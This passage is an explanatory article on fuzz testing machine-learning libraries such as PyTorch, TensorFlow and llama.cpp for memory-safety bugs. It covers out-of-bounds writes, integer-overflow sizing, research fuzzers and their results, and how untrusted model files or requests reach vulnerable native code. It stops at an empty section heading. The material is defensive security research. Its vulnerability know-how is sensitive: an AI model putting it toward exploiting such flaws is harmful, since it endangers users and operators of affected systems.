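# Fuzz testing machine-learning libraries for memory-safety bugs, and why such bugs matter when models run untrusted code

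## Machine-learning libraries, memory errors and fuzzing

In fuzz testing, or fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer looks for bugs by running other software on many generated inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow provide functions for building, training and running models. Most users call these functions from Python, whose interpreter checks every access to a list and raises an error when an index is out of range. But most of the arithmetic runs in native code, which is machine instructions compiled from C, C++ or CUDA (Nvidia's extension of C++ for graphics processors, or GPUs). Native code manages memory directly, and the Python interpreter does not check it, so a wrong size or index can make it read or overwrite memory that holds something else. This is called a memory error.

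Many bugs in a numerical library only produce a wrong answer or an error message. A memory error may also let whoever chose the input read secret data from the program or, in bad cases, take control of it. This matters most when the input, or the code that calls the library, comes from an untrusted source.

### From a Python call to a kernel

These libraries store data in tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays of numbers. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tensor by its data type, number of dimensions, shape and elements. The data type fixes how many bytes each number takes up, such as four for the common float32 and one for int8. The shape gives the length of each dimension. A tensor of shape (3, 4, 5) has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 elements, so in float32 it needs 240 bytes. Native code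 finds an element by calculating its position in memory from the indices and the tensor's layout, and many memory errors start in that calculation.

An operator is a basic computation that a library offers, such as addition or convolution. A kernel is the native function that carries out an operator on a particular device. (The core of an operating system, also called a kernel, is always the "operating-system kernel" here.) Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) follows one PyTorch operator, `torch.logaddexp`, down to its kernel. The operator takes two tensors and computes log(eˣ + eʸ) for each pair of corresponding elements.

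The Python line first calls a binding, an automatically generated C++ function that checks the types of the arguments and converts the Python objects into C++ ones. The call then reaches the dispatcher, which ezyang (2020) calls "a glorified if statement" in *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher*. The dispatcher selects the code to run according to the device that holds the tensors, their data type, their memory layout and whether PyTorch has to record the operation for training. If PyTorch does have to record it, the call passes through a layer that saves what the gradient calculation will need, then returns to the dispatcher. A wrapper for the chosen device allocates an output tensor and does other preparation before the kernel runs, looping over the elements. Red Hat counts more than 20 C++ calls that can lie between the Python line and this loop. Its shorter guide, *Understanding ATen*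 (2026), summarizes the route for a simple addition in six steps, the last of which returns the result to Python.

Most of the code on this route is generated. According to its developer wiki, PyTorch has roughly 2,000 operators, and its build process generates the bindings and much of the other connecting code from a single description file. A generated binding can check that an argument is an integer or a tensor, but not that the integer is valid for the shape of the tensor passed with it, because that depends on what the operator does. For example, Qin and colleagues describe TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution, which needs a four-dimensional input of one of six data types and a four-dimensional filter whose shape fits the input's. Programmers have to write checks like these for each operator. If a check is missing, the kernel runs with values its programmer never expected. Libraries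 also keep separate kernels for the CPU and the GPU, so the same operator can be sound on the CPU and faulty on the GPU.

Machine-learning libraries use native code, despite the risk of memory errors, because it is fast. Red Hat explains that Python alone is too slow to train and run large neural networks. An interpreter does extra work for every number it processes, while a compiled loop does the arithmetic directly, often on several elements in one instruction. Native code skips some of that extra work, including the check that each access falls inside the array. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends safer languages as a remedy but warns that even a safe language's interface to native code can overflow, and a machine-learning library used from Python is such an interface.

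### The kinds of memory error

A native program allocates a buffer of memory of a specific size, receives a pointer (the address where the buffer starts), and frees the buffer when it has finished with it. In C and C++, the programmer is largely responsible for making sure the program reads and writes only within the buffer and doesn't use it after freeing it.

An out-of-bounds write puts data before the start or past the end of a buffer. MITRE's smallest example is an array with room for three numbers, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and a line of code that stores a fourth at position 3. The effect depends on what is at that memory address. If the program isn't allowed to write there, the processor stops it and the program crashes. If the address holds part of another tensor, a few of that tensor's values change without an error message, which is called silent corruption. If it holds a return address,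 which is the location where the processor continues when a function ends, someone who can choose the written value may be able to control what the program does next.

An out-of-bounds read can expose sensitive data, even though it doesn't change memory. MITRE's *CWE-125* gives the example of a function that checks that an array index is below the array's length but not that it is non-negative, so a request for element −1 returns whatever lies before the array. That might be a cryptographic key or personal data. Heartbleed, the best-known bug of this type, let outsiders send an encryption library a message with a false length and get back parts of its memory, including private keys. Reads can also expose memory addresses. Operating systems place the parts of a program at random positions so that attackers cannot predict where they are, and a leaked address undoes much of that protection.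 A seemingly harmless read bug can therefore make a separate write bug far more reliable to exploit.

A use-after-free occurs when a program frees a buffer but keeps the old pointer and uses it later. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, an error branch frees a buffer and a later logging line tries to print it. Before the program uses the old pointer again, the allocator, which hands out memory, may have given the same bytes to another part of the program. Reading through the old pointer then leaks the new data, and writing through it corrupts them. The worst case is when the new data include function pointers, the addresses of code the program will call later, because overwriting one can redirect the program.

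In a double free, the program frees the same buffer twice and damages the allocator's records. This often causes a crash. According to MITRE's *CWE-415*, it can sometimes also make two later allocations return the same address. Two parts of the program then write to the same buffer, so anyone who controls the data in one part can change the data in the other.

A null-pointer dereference is usually the mildest of these errors. The program follows a pointer that holds the empty address, normally zero, and almost always crashes. MITRE's *CWE-476* lists code execution as possible only in rare circumstances, when address zero is real memory that privileged code can access. Its examples include a C++ library for running language models that dereferences a null pointer when a read operation fails. Such a crash is a nuisance for a researcher on a laptop, but on a server that handles thousands of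 people's requests in one process, it causes an outage that an attacker can repeat by sending the same input again.

To take control of a program through a memory error, an attacker needs some influence over what gets written and where, and has to get past protections such as randomised addresses. Most of the memory errors that a fuzzer finds first appear as crashes, and it takes further work to determine whether they could do anything else.

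### A size that wraps round

According to MITRE, an out-of-bounds read typically follows an earlier mistake in the program. In code that handles tensors, size calculations are a natural place for that mistake.

Take an array of 65,537 rows and 65,536 columns whose elements occupy one byte each. It needs

65,537 × 65,536 = 4,295,032,832 bytes.

Suppose the code keeps this product in an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The product does not fit. Like a car's odometer passing its last digit, the integer wraps round, and what remains is the product minus 2³²:

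4,295,032,832 − 4,294,967,296 = 65,536.

The program allocates 65,536 bytes, enough for exactly one row, but the kernel takes its loop limits from the shape, which has 65,537 rows. Any write from the second row onward is out of bounds. A kernel that filled the whole array would run about 4 GiB past the end of the buffer and almost certainly crash when it hit forbidden memory, but one that wrote only a few chosen rows might not crash.

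MITRE's *CWE-190* describes integer overflow in general and notes that the wrapped value may be negative. MITRE's *CWE-680* covers the specific case in which an overflowed size leads to a buffer that is too small, and then to writes past its end.

Wider integers make overflow rarer but don't rule it out. llama.cpp, a C and C++ program, runs language models from files in the GGUF format. Until a fix in early 2026, one of its functions could overflow when computing a tensor's size from the dimensions in such a file. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) gives an example in which the function returned 4 megabytes when the correct size was in the exabytes. Triggering the overflow doesn't require exabytes of memory, because a file can declare enormous dimensions in a few bytes. The wrong size also passed the program's own memory validation, which relied on the same faulty multiplication.

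### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing began when Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin noticed that line noise on a dial-up connection during a storm was crashing ordinary Unix programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how they then wrote a program named fuzz to produce streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of Unix. On most of the systems, between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung. One of the bugs came from a programming practice that had also created one of the security holes used by the Internet worm. The test was crude, since a program that gave a wrong answer but exited normally passed. *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a later account, dates the tests to 1988 and their publication to 1990.

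The next major advance was to use feedback from the program being tested. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which appeared in 2013, recorded which parts of a program each input reached and built new inputs from those that reached new code. libFuzzer later applied the same principle, but it runs the fuzzer and the code under test in one process. An older edition of LLVM's *libFuzzer* manual describes this approach as more fragile but potentially much faster, because it avoids starting a new process for each input. The original developers have since moved to another fuzzer, Centipede, and libFuzzer now receives little beyond bug fixes. Researchers still build on it, including Qin and colleagues in their work on PyTorch and TensorFlow.

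A modern fuzzer repeats this loop for as long as it runs:

1. Choose an input, a string of bytes, from a stored collection known as the corpus.
2. Mutate it: flip a bit, change, insert or delete some bytes, or splice it with another input.
3. Run the code under test on the result.
4. Observe whether the run failed and which parts of the code it executed.
5. Keep the new input in the corpus if it reached code that no earlier input had reached, and otherwise discard it. If the run failed, save the input to disk so that a developer can repeat the failure.

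The rule for keeping inputs in step 5 is called coverage guidance. A toy program in LLVM's *libFuzzer* manual shows why it helps. The program crashes only on inputs that begin with "HI!", and it checks those characters one at a time. A random three-byte string has a 1 in 16,777,216 chance of matching. With coverage guidance, the fuzzer keeps an input that starts with "H" because it passes the first check and reaches new code. The fuzzer then needs to find only the "I", and then the exclamation mark. In the run that LLVM prints, the last progress line before the crash is for input number 1,832. Another feature, which watches the values that the program compares and steers mutations towards them, accounts for some of this speed. Still, fuzzers of this type displaced purely random ones mostly because of the gap between a couple of thousand attempts and millions.

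A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but a function such as convolution takes tensors. A small program called a harness turns the bytes into arguments, calls the function under test and checks how the call ended. In an example from Qin and colleagues, the first byte is 19; the harness divides it by 12, the number of data types it supports, and the remainder, 7, stands for float32. The next byte sets the number of dimensions to two, the following eight bytes give the shape (3, 4), and the rest fill in the twelve elements. If the fuzzer changes the second byte by one, the tensor gains a third dimension. Mutated byte strings thus become different and mostly valid tensors. A harness also has to be fast and cope with any input, and it should behave the same way each time, since randomness inside it would make the coverage signal unreliable.

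The design of the harness determines which bugs the fuzzer can find. The one just described caps each dimension at 15, which keeps runs quick but prevents it from building the array of 65,537 rows. Removing the cap would allow that array, but by default libFuzzer reports a failure when the code under test allocates more than about 2 gigabytes at once. A correct library would exceed that limit by allocating 4.3 gigabytes for the array, while the faulty library, with its buffer of 65,536 bytes, would stay under it.

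It would also pass the crash test if the stray write landed in memory the program owned. A fuzzer on its own detects only crashes, hangs and excessive memory use, so it misses silent corruption. A sanitizer catches much of this corruption by checking memory accesses while the program runs and reporting the bad ones. LLVM recommends combining libFuzzer with a sanitizer in most cases. The sanitizer detects only errors that some input triggers, and the fuzzer supplies the inputs. The sanitizer's report shows where the bad access happened, which can be far from the mistake that caused it.

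Not every crash is a memory error. Qin and colleagues fuzzed PyTorch's `fmod`, which computes remainders, and found a large negative number that crashes the program with a floating-point exception, an arithmetic fault. PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug, but nothing in that description indicates that the program read or wrote the wrong memory.

### How untrusted material reaches native code

A fuzzing harness calls a library function directly, but an outsider can reach that function only through input that the surrounding software accepts. There are four main routes.

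The most familiar kind of untrusted input is data to be processed. An application that classifies photographs must decode each file before it can build a tensor, so anyone who can submit a photograph can choose every byte the decoder reads. Decoders are native code with a long record of failures, and MITRE's list of real double frees includes two triggered by malformed GIF images.

Untrusted input can also reach a library through model files, since people often download checkpoints, the files that store a model's parameters, from strangers. A loader has to read names, sizes and offsets from the file before it can place anything in memory, and the llama.cpp overflow was in a calculation that used such values. Some formats also store the model's operations, so whoever made the file also chooses some of the arguments that the kernels receive.

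Arguments can also come from a program. A Python script that calls an operator with a negative size or two mismatched shapes passes those values to the kernel unless a check stops them. Most fuzzing of PyTorch and TensorFlow imitates this route, and the security impact of the bugs it finds is the hardest to judge. Someone who can run a script already has whatever access the script has. A memory error gives that person something new only if a trust boundary, which code should not be able to cross without permission, separates the script from whatever the error exposes.

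Finally, untrusted input can arrive in network messages. An inference server loads a model and answers requests to it, often from many users at once. Each request has its own lengths and shapes. MITRE gives the example of a function that copies a message from a network connection, using the length stated in the message without checking it. If the stated length exceeds the real one, the function reads past the end of the message. The sender doesn't need an account on the machine or a victim who opens a file.

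The same faulty kernel can therefore be a minor defect in one product and a serious vulnerability in another, depending on which of these routes reaches it and who can use that route.

### CVEs and severity scores

When an authorised body accepts a vulnerability report, it assigns the vulnerability a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2026-33298. The CVE record names the affected software, describes the flaw and usually lists the version that contains the fix. Databases then add details such as the types of weakness involved. NIST's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), for another overflow in llama.cpp, lists an integer overflow and a buffer overflow.

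A CVE makes a bug easy to track, but CVE counts measure bugs only roughly. *IvySyn* (Christou, 2023) reports that the fuzzer of the same name found 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch, of which 39 had received CVEs.

Many records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical. A formula calculates the score from the scorer's answers to a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an account or user action, and how badly it could harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

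The answers behind a severity score leave room for judgement. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives that GGUF overflow a score of 7.8. An earlier integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF reader scored 8.9 under a newer version of the scoring system. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) lists the answers behind the 8.9, including that the attack works over the network and needs no action by any user. Yet the flaw is in code that reads a model file, and on most machines somebody has to fetch and load that file. The answers therefore suit a service that loads whatever strangers upload, but rather poorly fit a careful person with one trusted model.

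A score also describes the flaw in general and gives little information about any one installation. SUSE, which distributes Linux, publishes its own assessment of CVE-2026-33298 beside GitHub's. It rates the flaw "important" but states on the same page that the flaw does not affect its products.

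## Generating arguments that reach the native code

A fuzzer that picks arguments at random mostly exercises the argument checks. A convolution operator, for example, compares the shapes of its inputs before its kernel runs, and raises an ordinary Python error if they don't fit together. Arguments copied from a tutorial pass every check but seldom reveal new bugs, because developers' own tests already use similar ones. The fuzzer needs arguments whose types and shapes are correct enough for the kernel to run, but which include an extreme value that the kernel's programmer overlooked.

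A valid call may have to meet many conditions. For PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution, Kim, Kim and colleagues reduce the checks to seven in *Lightweight Concolic Testing via Path-Condition Synthesis for Deep Learning Libraries*. The input and the filter must both have four dimensions. The filter's first dimension must be at least as large as an argument called `groups`, and divisible by it. The input's second dimension must equal the filter's second dimension multiplied by `groups`. The filter must fit inside the padded image in both height and width.

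If a fuzzer gets the number of dimensions right, sets `groups` to 1 and draws every length from 1 to 15, the input's second dimension will match the filter's in only one call out of fifteen. A harness that decodes bytes into tensors, like the one Qin and colleagues describe, can make each tensor valid by itself, but decoding alone doesn't make two tensors fit each other. Mutation has the same problem, because changing one length in a matching pair usually breaks the match.

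TensorFlow's three-dimensional max pooling had a bug behind such checks. Max pooling slides a window over the data and keeps the largest value at each position. *DocTer* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the operator crashed when the window size was zero, because the kernel divided by it. To reach that division, a call needed a five-dimensional input and a padding argument that was exactly "VALID" or "SAME", which a random string will almost never be. TensorFlow's developers then added a check that every window length is above zero. The crash was an arithmetic fault, like the one in PyTorch's `fmod`.

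### Recording calls in existing code

A Python function's definition doesn't have to give the types of its arguments. PyTorch's convolution has a default padding of 0, which suggests an integer, but the padding can also be a pair of integers or a string such as "same". FreeFuzz, the fuzzer presented in *Free Lunch for Testing* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2022), gets type information by recording real calls. It wraps 2,530 PyTorch and TensorFlow functions to record their arguments, then runs about 1,000 code snippets from the libraries' documentation, almost 3,000 developers' tests and 202 publicly available models. The records are more precise than Python's own types. FreeFuzz stores a tensor as, for example, "four-dimensional, float32" rather than just "tensor".

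FreeFuzz then picks a recorded call and changes one or more of its arguments. It may change an argument's type, for example by adding a dimension to a tensor, or replace its value with a random one. It may also reuse a value recorded for an argument with the same name and type in another function, preferring functions whose definitions have similar text. For example, a `dilation` value for max pooling is most likely to come from convolution. Reusing values this way gives FreeFuzz plausible inputs for functions that few programs call.

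Wei and colleagues reported 49 bugs, 38 of which developers confirmed as previously unknown. The method tests for wrong answers and unexpectedly slow code as well as crashes, so the total is not a count of memory errors.

FreeFuzz can only start from calls that somebody has already written. Its records covered 1,158 of the 2,530 functions, so more than half had no example to mutate. The three sources of code overlapped little, with only 59 PyTorch functions and 62 TensorFlow functions appearing in all three, so more code would probably extend the coverage. More code wouldn't fix FreeFuzz's other weakness, though. It stores values but no rules about how they relate, so a random change to one shape can make the whole call invalid.

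### Extracting rules from documentation

Documentation states many of these rules in plain English. TensorFlow 2.1 had 2,334 pages of it, too many to convert into formal constraints by hand. DocTer, the tool that found the pooling bug, learns to do the conversion from a sample of about 30% of the parameters, which people annotate with the correct constraints. It replaces specific terms with placeholders, so that "float32" and "int64" become the same symbol, and parses each sentence. It then looks for fragments that reliably go with a constraint. In the annotated sample, the phrase "of type" followed by a data type always described the argument's data type, so DocTer turns that pattern into a rule and applies it to every page. From "a 4-D Tensor of type float" it extracts the constraints that the argument must be a tensor, have four dimensions and contain floating-point numbers.

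Xie and colleagues extracted 16,035 constraints for 2,415 functions in TensorFlow, PyTorch and MXNet, with a precision of 85.4%. DocTer uses the constraints to generate both inputs that obey them, including boundary values such as zero and the largest integer, and inputs that deliberately break them. A library should reject a bad argument with an error message, so a crash on such an input usually means that a check is missing. After one such crash was reported, a developer told Xie and colleagues, "A segmentation fault is never OK". (A segmentation fault is the crash that occurs when a program accesses memory it has no permission to use.) DocTer found 94 bugs, while a version without the constraints found 59. One of the 94 received a CVE.

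The method depends on how much the documentation covers. *ACETest* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran DocTer on later versions of the libraries and extracted constraints for 608 TensorFlow operators but only 205 PyTorch operators, because the remaining operators had no usable documentation. Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues note that functions meant for a library's own developers tend to be poorly documented, and fuzzers have left many of them untested.

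DocTer also treats each argument separately. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this misses a rule relating the two tensors that `torch.add` adds. Their shapes must be compatible under a convention called broadcasting. Counting back from the last dimension, each pair of lengths must be equal or include a 1, and one tensor may run out of dimensions before the other. Shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) are compatible, while (3, 4) and (2, 4) are not. The documentation defines broadcasting on a separate page, and none of DocTer's five constraints for `torch.add` covers it. Other rules are undocumented. Naziri and colleagues give the example of transposed convolution, in which one padding argument must be smaller than the stride.

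### IvySyn: fuzzing from inside the library

The C++ function underneath a Python function has to declare its types, even though the Python function may not. Christou's IvySyn uses these type declarations to fuzz each kernel directly. It takes a library's source code and its developers' tests, and produces short Python scripts that crash the library. Christou ran it on TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11, which are now old, so the results may not apply to current versions.

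IvySyn first has to find the kernels. PyTorch lists most of its kernels, with their argument types, in the description file from which it generates its bindings. In TensorFlow, each kernel is a class with a `Compute` method. IvySyn renames each kernel's original function and puts a wrapper in its place under the old name. The wrapper for PyTorch's cosine similarity, for example, takes two tensors, an integer and a floating-point number. When the library calls the wrapper, the wrapper runs the original function repeatedly with mutated arguments. It then runs the function once with the original arguments and returns that result, so the calling program can continue.

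IvySyn skips some kernels, including 80 in TensorFlow that share data with other parts of the program. It wrapped 1,440 kernels across the two libraries.

A fuzzer can't call these kernels in isolation, because they rely on other functions having run first and set global variables. Without that context, a failure might be an artefact of the test. IvySyn gets the context from the developers' tests. A supervising process runs them, and fuzzing starts whenever a test reaches a wrapped kernel. IvySyn logs each combination of arguments as it runs, so it can recover the ones responsible if the kernel crashes. After a crash, the supervisor repeats the test until it finishes normally. The tests reached 1,159 of the wrapped kernels. About a fifth went untested because no developer's test used them.

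The mutated arguments come from pools, one for each type. To decide what to put in them, Christou studied about 240 CVEs in TensorFlow, along with PyTorch bug reports about memory errors. Crashes commonly came from very large positive or negative values, empty lists and tensors, and tensors with many dimensions. The pool for tensors therefore contains:

- tensors whose dimensions have random lengths, including zero
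- tensors with an empty shape
- tensors filled with one very large positive or negative number
- tensors with up to 15 dimensions

IvySyn's pools for single numbers hold zero and extreme values, and its pool for strings holds an empty string and very long ones. IvySyn also adds the arguments from the developer's test to the pools, so a strange value can appear beside ordinary ones. This is called type-aware mutation, since every value has a type that the kernel accepts. IvySyn tries every combination, stopping early if 20 minutes pass, and does not use coverage guidance.

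A crash found this way may be impossible to cause from Python, either because no Python function leads to the kernel or because the function rejects the arguments first. For each crash, IvySyn converts the recorded C++ arguments into Python ones and looks up the binding that leads to the kernel. It then writes and runs a script that makes the call, and checks whether the library crashes again. Of 184 crashes, 135 passed this test (86 of 103 in TensorFlow and 49 of 81 in PyTorch). Almost all of the PyTorch failures were in kernels without a Python binding. Four of the TensorFlow failures didn't recur in the package that ordinary users install. This work uncovered the 61 vulnerabilities that developers fixed, including the 39 CVEs.

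The scripts call the bindings, which are public, though most users never call them by name. TensorFlow's documented functions sometimes make extra checks on arguments before passing them to a binding. A script can bypass those checks by calling the binding directly, but someone who only submits data to an application can't. A reproduced crash is therefore good evidence of what a Python program can do to the library, but weaker evidence of what a remote user can do.

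### A position checked on one side only

TensorFlow's EditDistance operator counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. To find where to store each result in the output buffer, the kernel takes indices from the caller's tensors, multiplies each by the number of elements that one step in that dimension skips, and adds up the products.

An output of 4 rows and 5 columns has 20 elements. Moving down one row skips 5 elements, so the indices (2, 3) give position 2 × 5 + 3 = 13, and (−2, 0) give −2 × 5 + 0 = −10. The kernel checked that the position was below the number of elements but, as in MITRE's example of an out-of-bounds read, did not check that it was at least zero. With the indices (−2, 0), it would write the result ten elements before the start of the buffer.

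IvySyn's crashing input included a tensor of indices filled with a single huge negative number. The tensor had an acceptable data type and shape, and the code did not check for negative indices before writing to memory. The fix added this lower bound to the existing check. The bug received a high severity score because an attacker who controls the indices has some control over where the code writes.

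### Which mutations caused the crashes

Random dimension sizes did best, with 46 of the 135 reproduced crashes. The table adds together Christou's results for the two libraries.

| Mutation | Segmentation faults | Aborts | Arithmetic faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensors with random dimension sizes | 29 | 10 | 7 | 46 |
| Tensors filled with extreme values | 2 | 22 | 1 | 25 |
| Original arguments in a new arrangement | 2 | 17 | 0 | 19 |
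| Lists with extreme values | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Zero values | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Tensors with an empty shape | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Extreme single values | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Empty lists | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tensors with very many dimensions | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 59 | 56 | 20 | 135 |

All 56 aborts were in TensorFlow, which deliberately stops the program when an internal sanity check fails. These aborts don't corrupt memory, so the segmentation faults are the ones to check for memory errors, although about half of those Christou analysed were null-pointer dereferences. Random sizes caused 29 of the 59 segmentation faults, and extreme numbers in lists or single arguments caused another 19. This fits how kernels work, since they calculate buffer sizes and positions from shapes and from arguments such as strides and axes, while the numbers inside a tensor are usually used only in arithmetic.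 EditDistance was an exception because its tensors held indices.

### IvySyn against Atheris and DocTer

Christou compared IvySyn with Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, on 308 TensorFlow kernels and 283 PyTorch kernels. Atheris needs a harness for each function, so Christou generated two kinds. One left Atheris to guess the types of the arguments, and the other supplied the types that IvySyn had collected. Each tool ran five times, with up to 20 minutes per kernel. These are the median numbers of crashes:

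| | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| IvySyn | 71 | 23 |
| Atheris with types | 59 | 17 |
| Atheris without types | 35 | 8 |

IvySyn was also much faster. It finished the TensorFlow kernels in about 9 hours, while Atheris with types took about 85.

The two Atheris rows give the clearest evidence for the value of types because both use the same fuzzing engine. Type information raised Atheris's median from 35 crashes to 59 in TensorFlow and doubled it in PyTorch. IvySyn's remaining lead is harder to interpret because its pools came from a study of past bugs in these same two libraries, which Christou acknowledges may favour it. The comparison also covered only kernels for which IvySyn could generate a Python script, since the Atheris harnesses depended on those scripts.

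Over all five runs, the Atheris variants found seven TensorFlow crashes and five PyTorch crashes that IvySyn missed. Four of these needed an argument of the wrong type, which IvySyn never passes. The others needed values that weren't in its pools. More time would not have helped IvySyn find them, because it stops when it runs out of combinations.

The comparison with DocTer was closer. Christou ran both tools ten times on 125 TensorFlow kernels and 105 PyTorch kernels whose DocTer annotations were still usable. IvySyn found a median of 15 reproducible crashes in TensorFlow and 11 in PyTorch, compared with 12 and 7 for DocTer. Across all ten runs, the tools found 44 different crashes, but only 14 were found by both, so there's a good case for running both. DocTer found crashes that IvySyn missed for two main reasons. Some TensorFlow arguments are stored in the kernel object and never pass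 through `Compute`, so IvySyn's wrapper doesn't intercept them. DocTer also fills a tensor with many different random numbers, whereas IvySyn repeats a single one.

### Reading the checks in the source code

Requirements such as two shapes having to match are in the library's own checks, not in the argument types, and Shi and colleagues built ACETest to extract them. TensorFlow and PyTorch operators check their arguments before doing anything else, and call a specific error function if a check fails. ACETest finds each such call in the source code and works backwards to the comparisons that lead to it. It then lists the paths through the checking code that reach the main computation.

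Along each route, ACETest tracks the properties a caller controls, such as a tensor's data type, number of dimensions and shape, and turns every comparison into a formula. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then supplies arguments that should pass these checks. After each solution, ACETest adds a formula that rules it out, so the next one must be different. ACETest gives random values to properties that appear in no formula, and occasionally replaces a length or number with an extremely large one.

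This works well for finding missing checks. ACETest satisfies the checks the programmer wrote, but a forgotten check produces no formula, so the value stays random and reaches the kernel. In TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution, for example, the main computation crashed on an input with zero elements. The operator has seven parameters, and at least five of them are used to calculate the output's shape. ACETest was the only tool in the comparison whose arguments passed the operator's checks and triggered the bug.

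Shi and colleagues tested 610 operators in TensorFlow 2.9 and 485 in PyTorch 1.13, on CPUs and GPUs. They also ran a version of ACETest that used the types but not the extracted constraints. The first two columns below give the share of generated calls that passed all the checks, and the last gives the number of crash bugs found across both libraries.

| | Calls passing, TensorFlow | Calls passing, PyTorch | Crash bugs |
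|---|---|---|---|
| DocTer | 12.4% | 18.3% | 57 |
| ACETest, types only | 24.2% | 32.0% | 109 |
| ACETest | 32.5% | 43.7% | 168 |

Types again accounted for many of the bugs, and adding the constraints increased the number found by about half. FreeFuzz found 23 crash bugs in the same experiment, but that count understates its ability because Shi and colleagues didn't count wrong answers and used newer versions of the libraries, in which developers had already fixed many of the easier bugs. Of the 168 bugs ACETest found, 108 were new and five received CVEs.

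Even with constraints, most of ACETest's calls failed a check. Shi and colleagues examined 25 operators from each library by hand and found that every extracted constraint was correct but many were missing, especially in PyTorch. ACETest follows a loop only once, so it loses conditions that apply to each dimension. It also ignores conditions on a tensor's contents, which would include the one on positions in EditDistance. Because its inputs are always meant to reach the main computation, it doesn't test the checking code. The other tools found 60 bugs that ACETest missed, nearly as many as the 63 that only ACETest found.

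### Inferring the checks from what the program does

Another approach is to try inputs and see which ones pass the checks, rather than read the checks themselves. PathFinder, built by Kim and colleagues, adapts an established technique called concolic testing. The traditional version runs a program on a real input and builds a formula for every branch it takes. It then solves a modified formula to find an input that takes a different branch. Tracking all these formulas is very slow in a library as large as PyTorch. Solvers also perform poorly when a formula multiplies two unknowns, as the convolution's conditions do.

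PathFinder records only which branches each run takes, then guesses the conditions that lead to them. Suppose the first random input to the convolution has four dimensions and passes the opening check, and the second has three and fails. PathFinder gives both to a program synthesiser, which looks for a simple condition that is true of the first and false of the second. It might propose "more than three dimensions". The real rule is "exactly four", but the guess is good enough to generate the next input, and PathFinder will correct it when a five-dimensional tensor fails the check. PathFinder keeps alternating between solving its current conditions to get new inputs and using the results to correct those conditions.

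For the simplified convolution, PathFinder inferred three of the seven conditions exactly and three approximately, and dropped the seventh, but it still reached the computation. On PyTorch 2.2 and TensorFlow 2.16, it covered 67% more branches on average than earlier fuzzers. Kim and colleagues reported 61 crash bugs. Developers confirmed 59 as previously unknown and had fixed 32. The comparison with IvySyn is less informative because IvySyn can't measure coverage after a crash. Kim and colleagues had to compare the two on kernels that IvySyn did not crash, which excludes the kernels where IvySyn succeeded in causing crashes.

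PathFinder has trouble with branches that go different ways on identical inputs, for instance because of random numbers. There were an average of 103 such branches per PyTorch function and 2,571 per TensorFlow function, and PathFinder started more slowly on TensorFlow. Its settings also require every dimension of a tensor to have a length of at least 1, so it would never produce the empty input that crashed TensorFlow's convolution.

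### Constraints proposed by a language model

Both ways of using the code fail on the broadcasting rule. In `torch.add`, the check is several calls below the Python function, inside a loop over the dimensions. Naziri and colleagues report that the number of possible paths through the code grows too quickly for ACETest, and that PathFinder can't infer the condition precisely. Their tool, Centaur, gets candidate rules from a language model, which was presumably trained on a lot of PyTorch code and documentation.

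Centaur gives the model the function's documentation, error messages from failed calls and a small formal language for writing rules about tensors. It rejects any answer that doesn't follow that language. It then tests each proposed rule on a set of valid calls, which a language model also writes and Centaur varies, and discards any rule that a valid call breaks. A constraint solver uses the remaining rules to generate new arguments, with random sampling for variety. For `torch.add`, this process produced a complete statement of the broadcasting rule.

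Of the inputs Centaur generated in tests, 98.2% for PyTorch and 99.2% for TensorFlow were valid. Those rates were at least 28 percentage points higher than those of ACETest, PathFinder and TitanFuzz (which has a language model write whole test programs). Naziri and colleagues found 26 new bugs, 18 of which developers had confirmed. Another recent tool, described in *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries*, extracts conditions from a function and its counterpart in a second library, then compares the two functions' results.

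The large gain in valid inputs brought only a small gain in coverage over some other tools. Centaur covered 203 more branches than TitanFuzz and 150 more than ACETest, but 9,608 more than PathFinder. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' results, in which PathFinder was well ahead of both TitanFuzz and ACETest. The two groups may have used different functions, library versions or time limits, but the ranking of these tools is still less settled than it looks from either paper alone.

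A fuzzer that tries only valid inputs can also miss memory errors. Centaur learns its rules from calls that work. If every example call to a pooling function has a positive window size, Centaur will keep a rule requiring a positive size, whether or not the library enforces it. A fuzzer that obeyed this rule would never try zero, the value that crashed TensorFlow's max pooling.

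## Coverage guidance and language models in fuzzing

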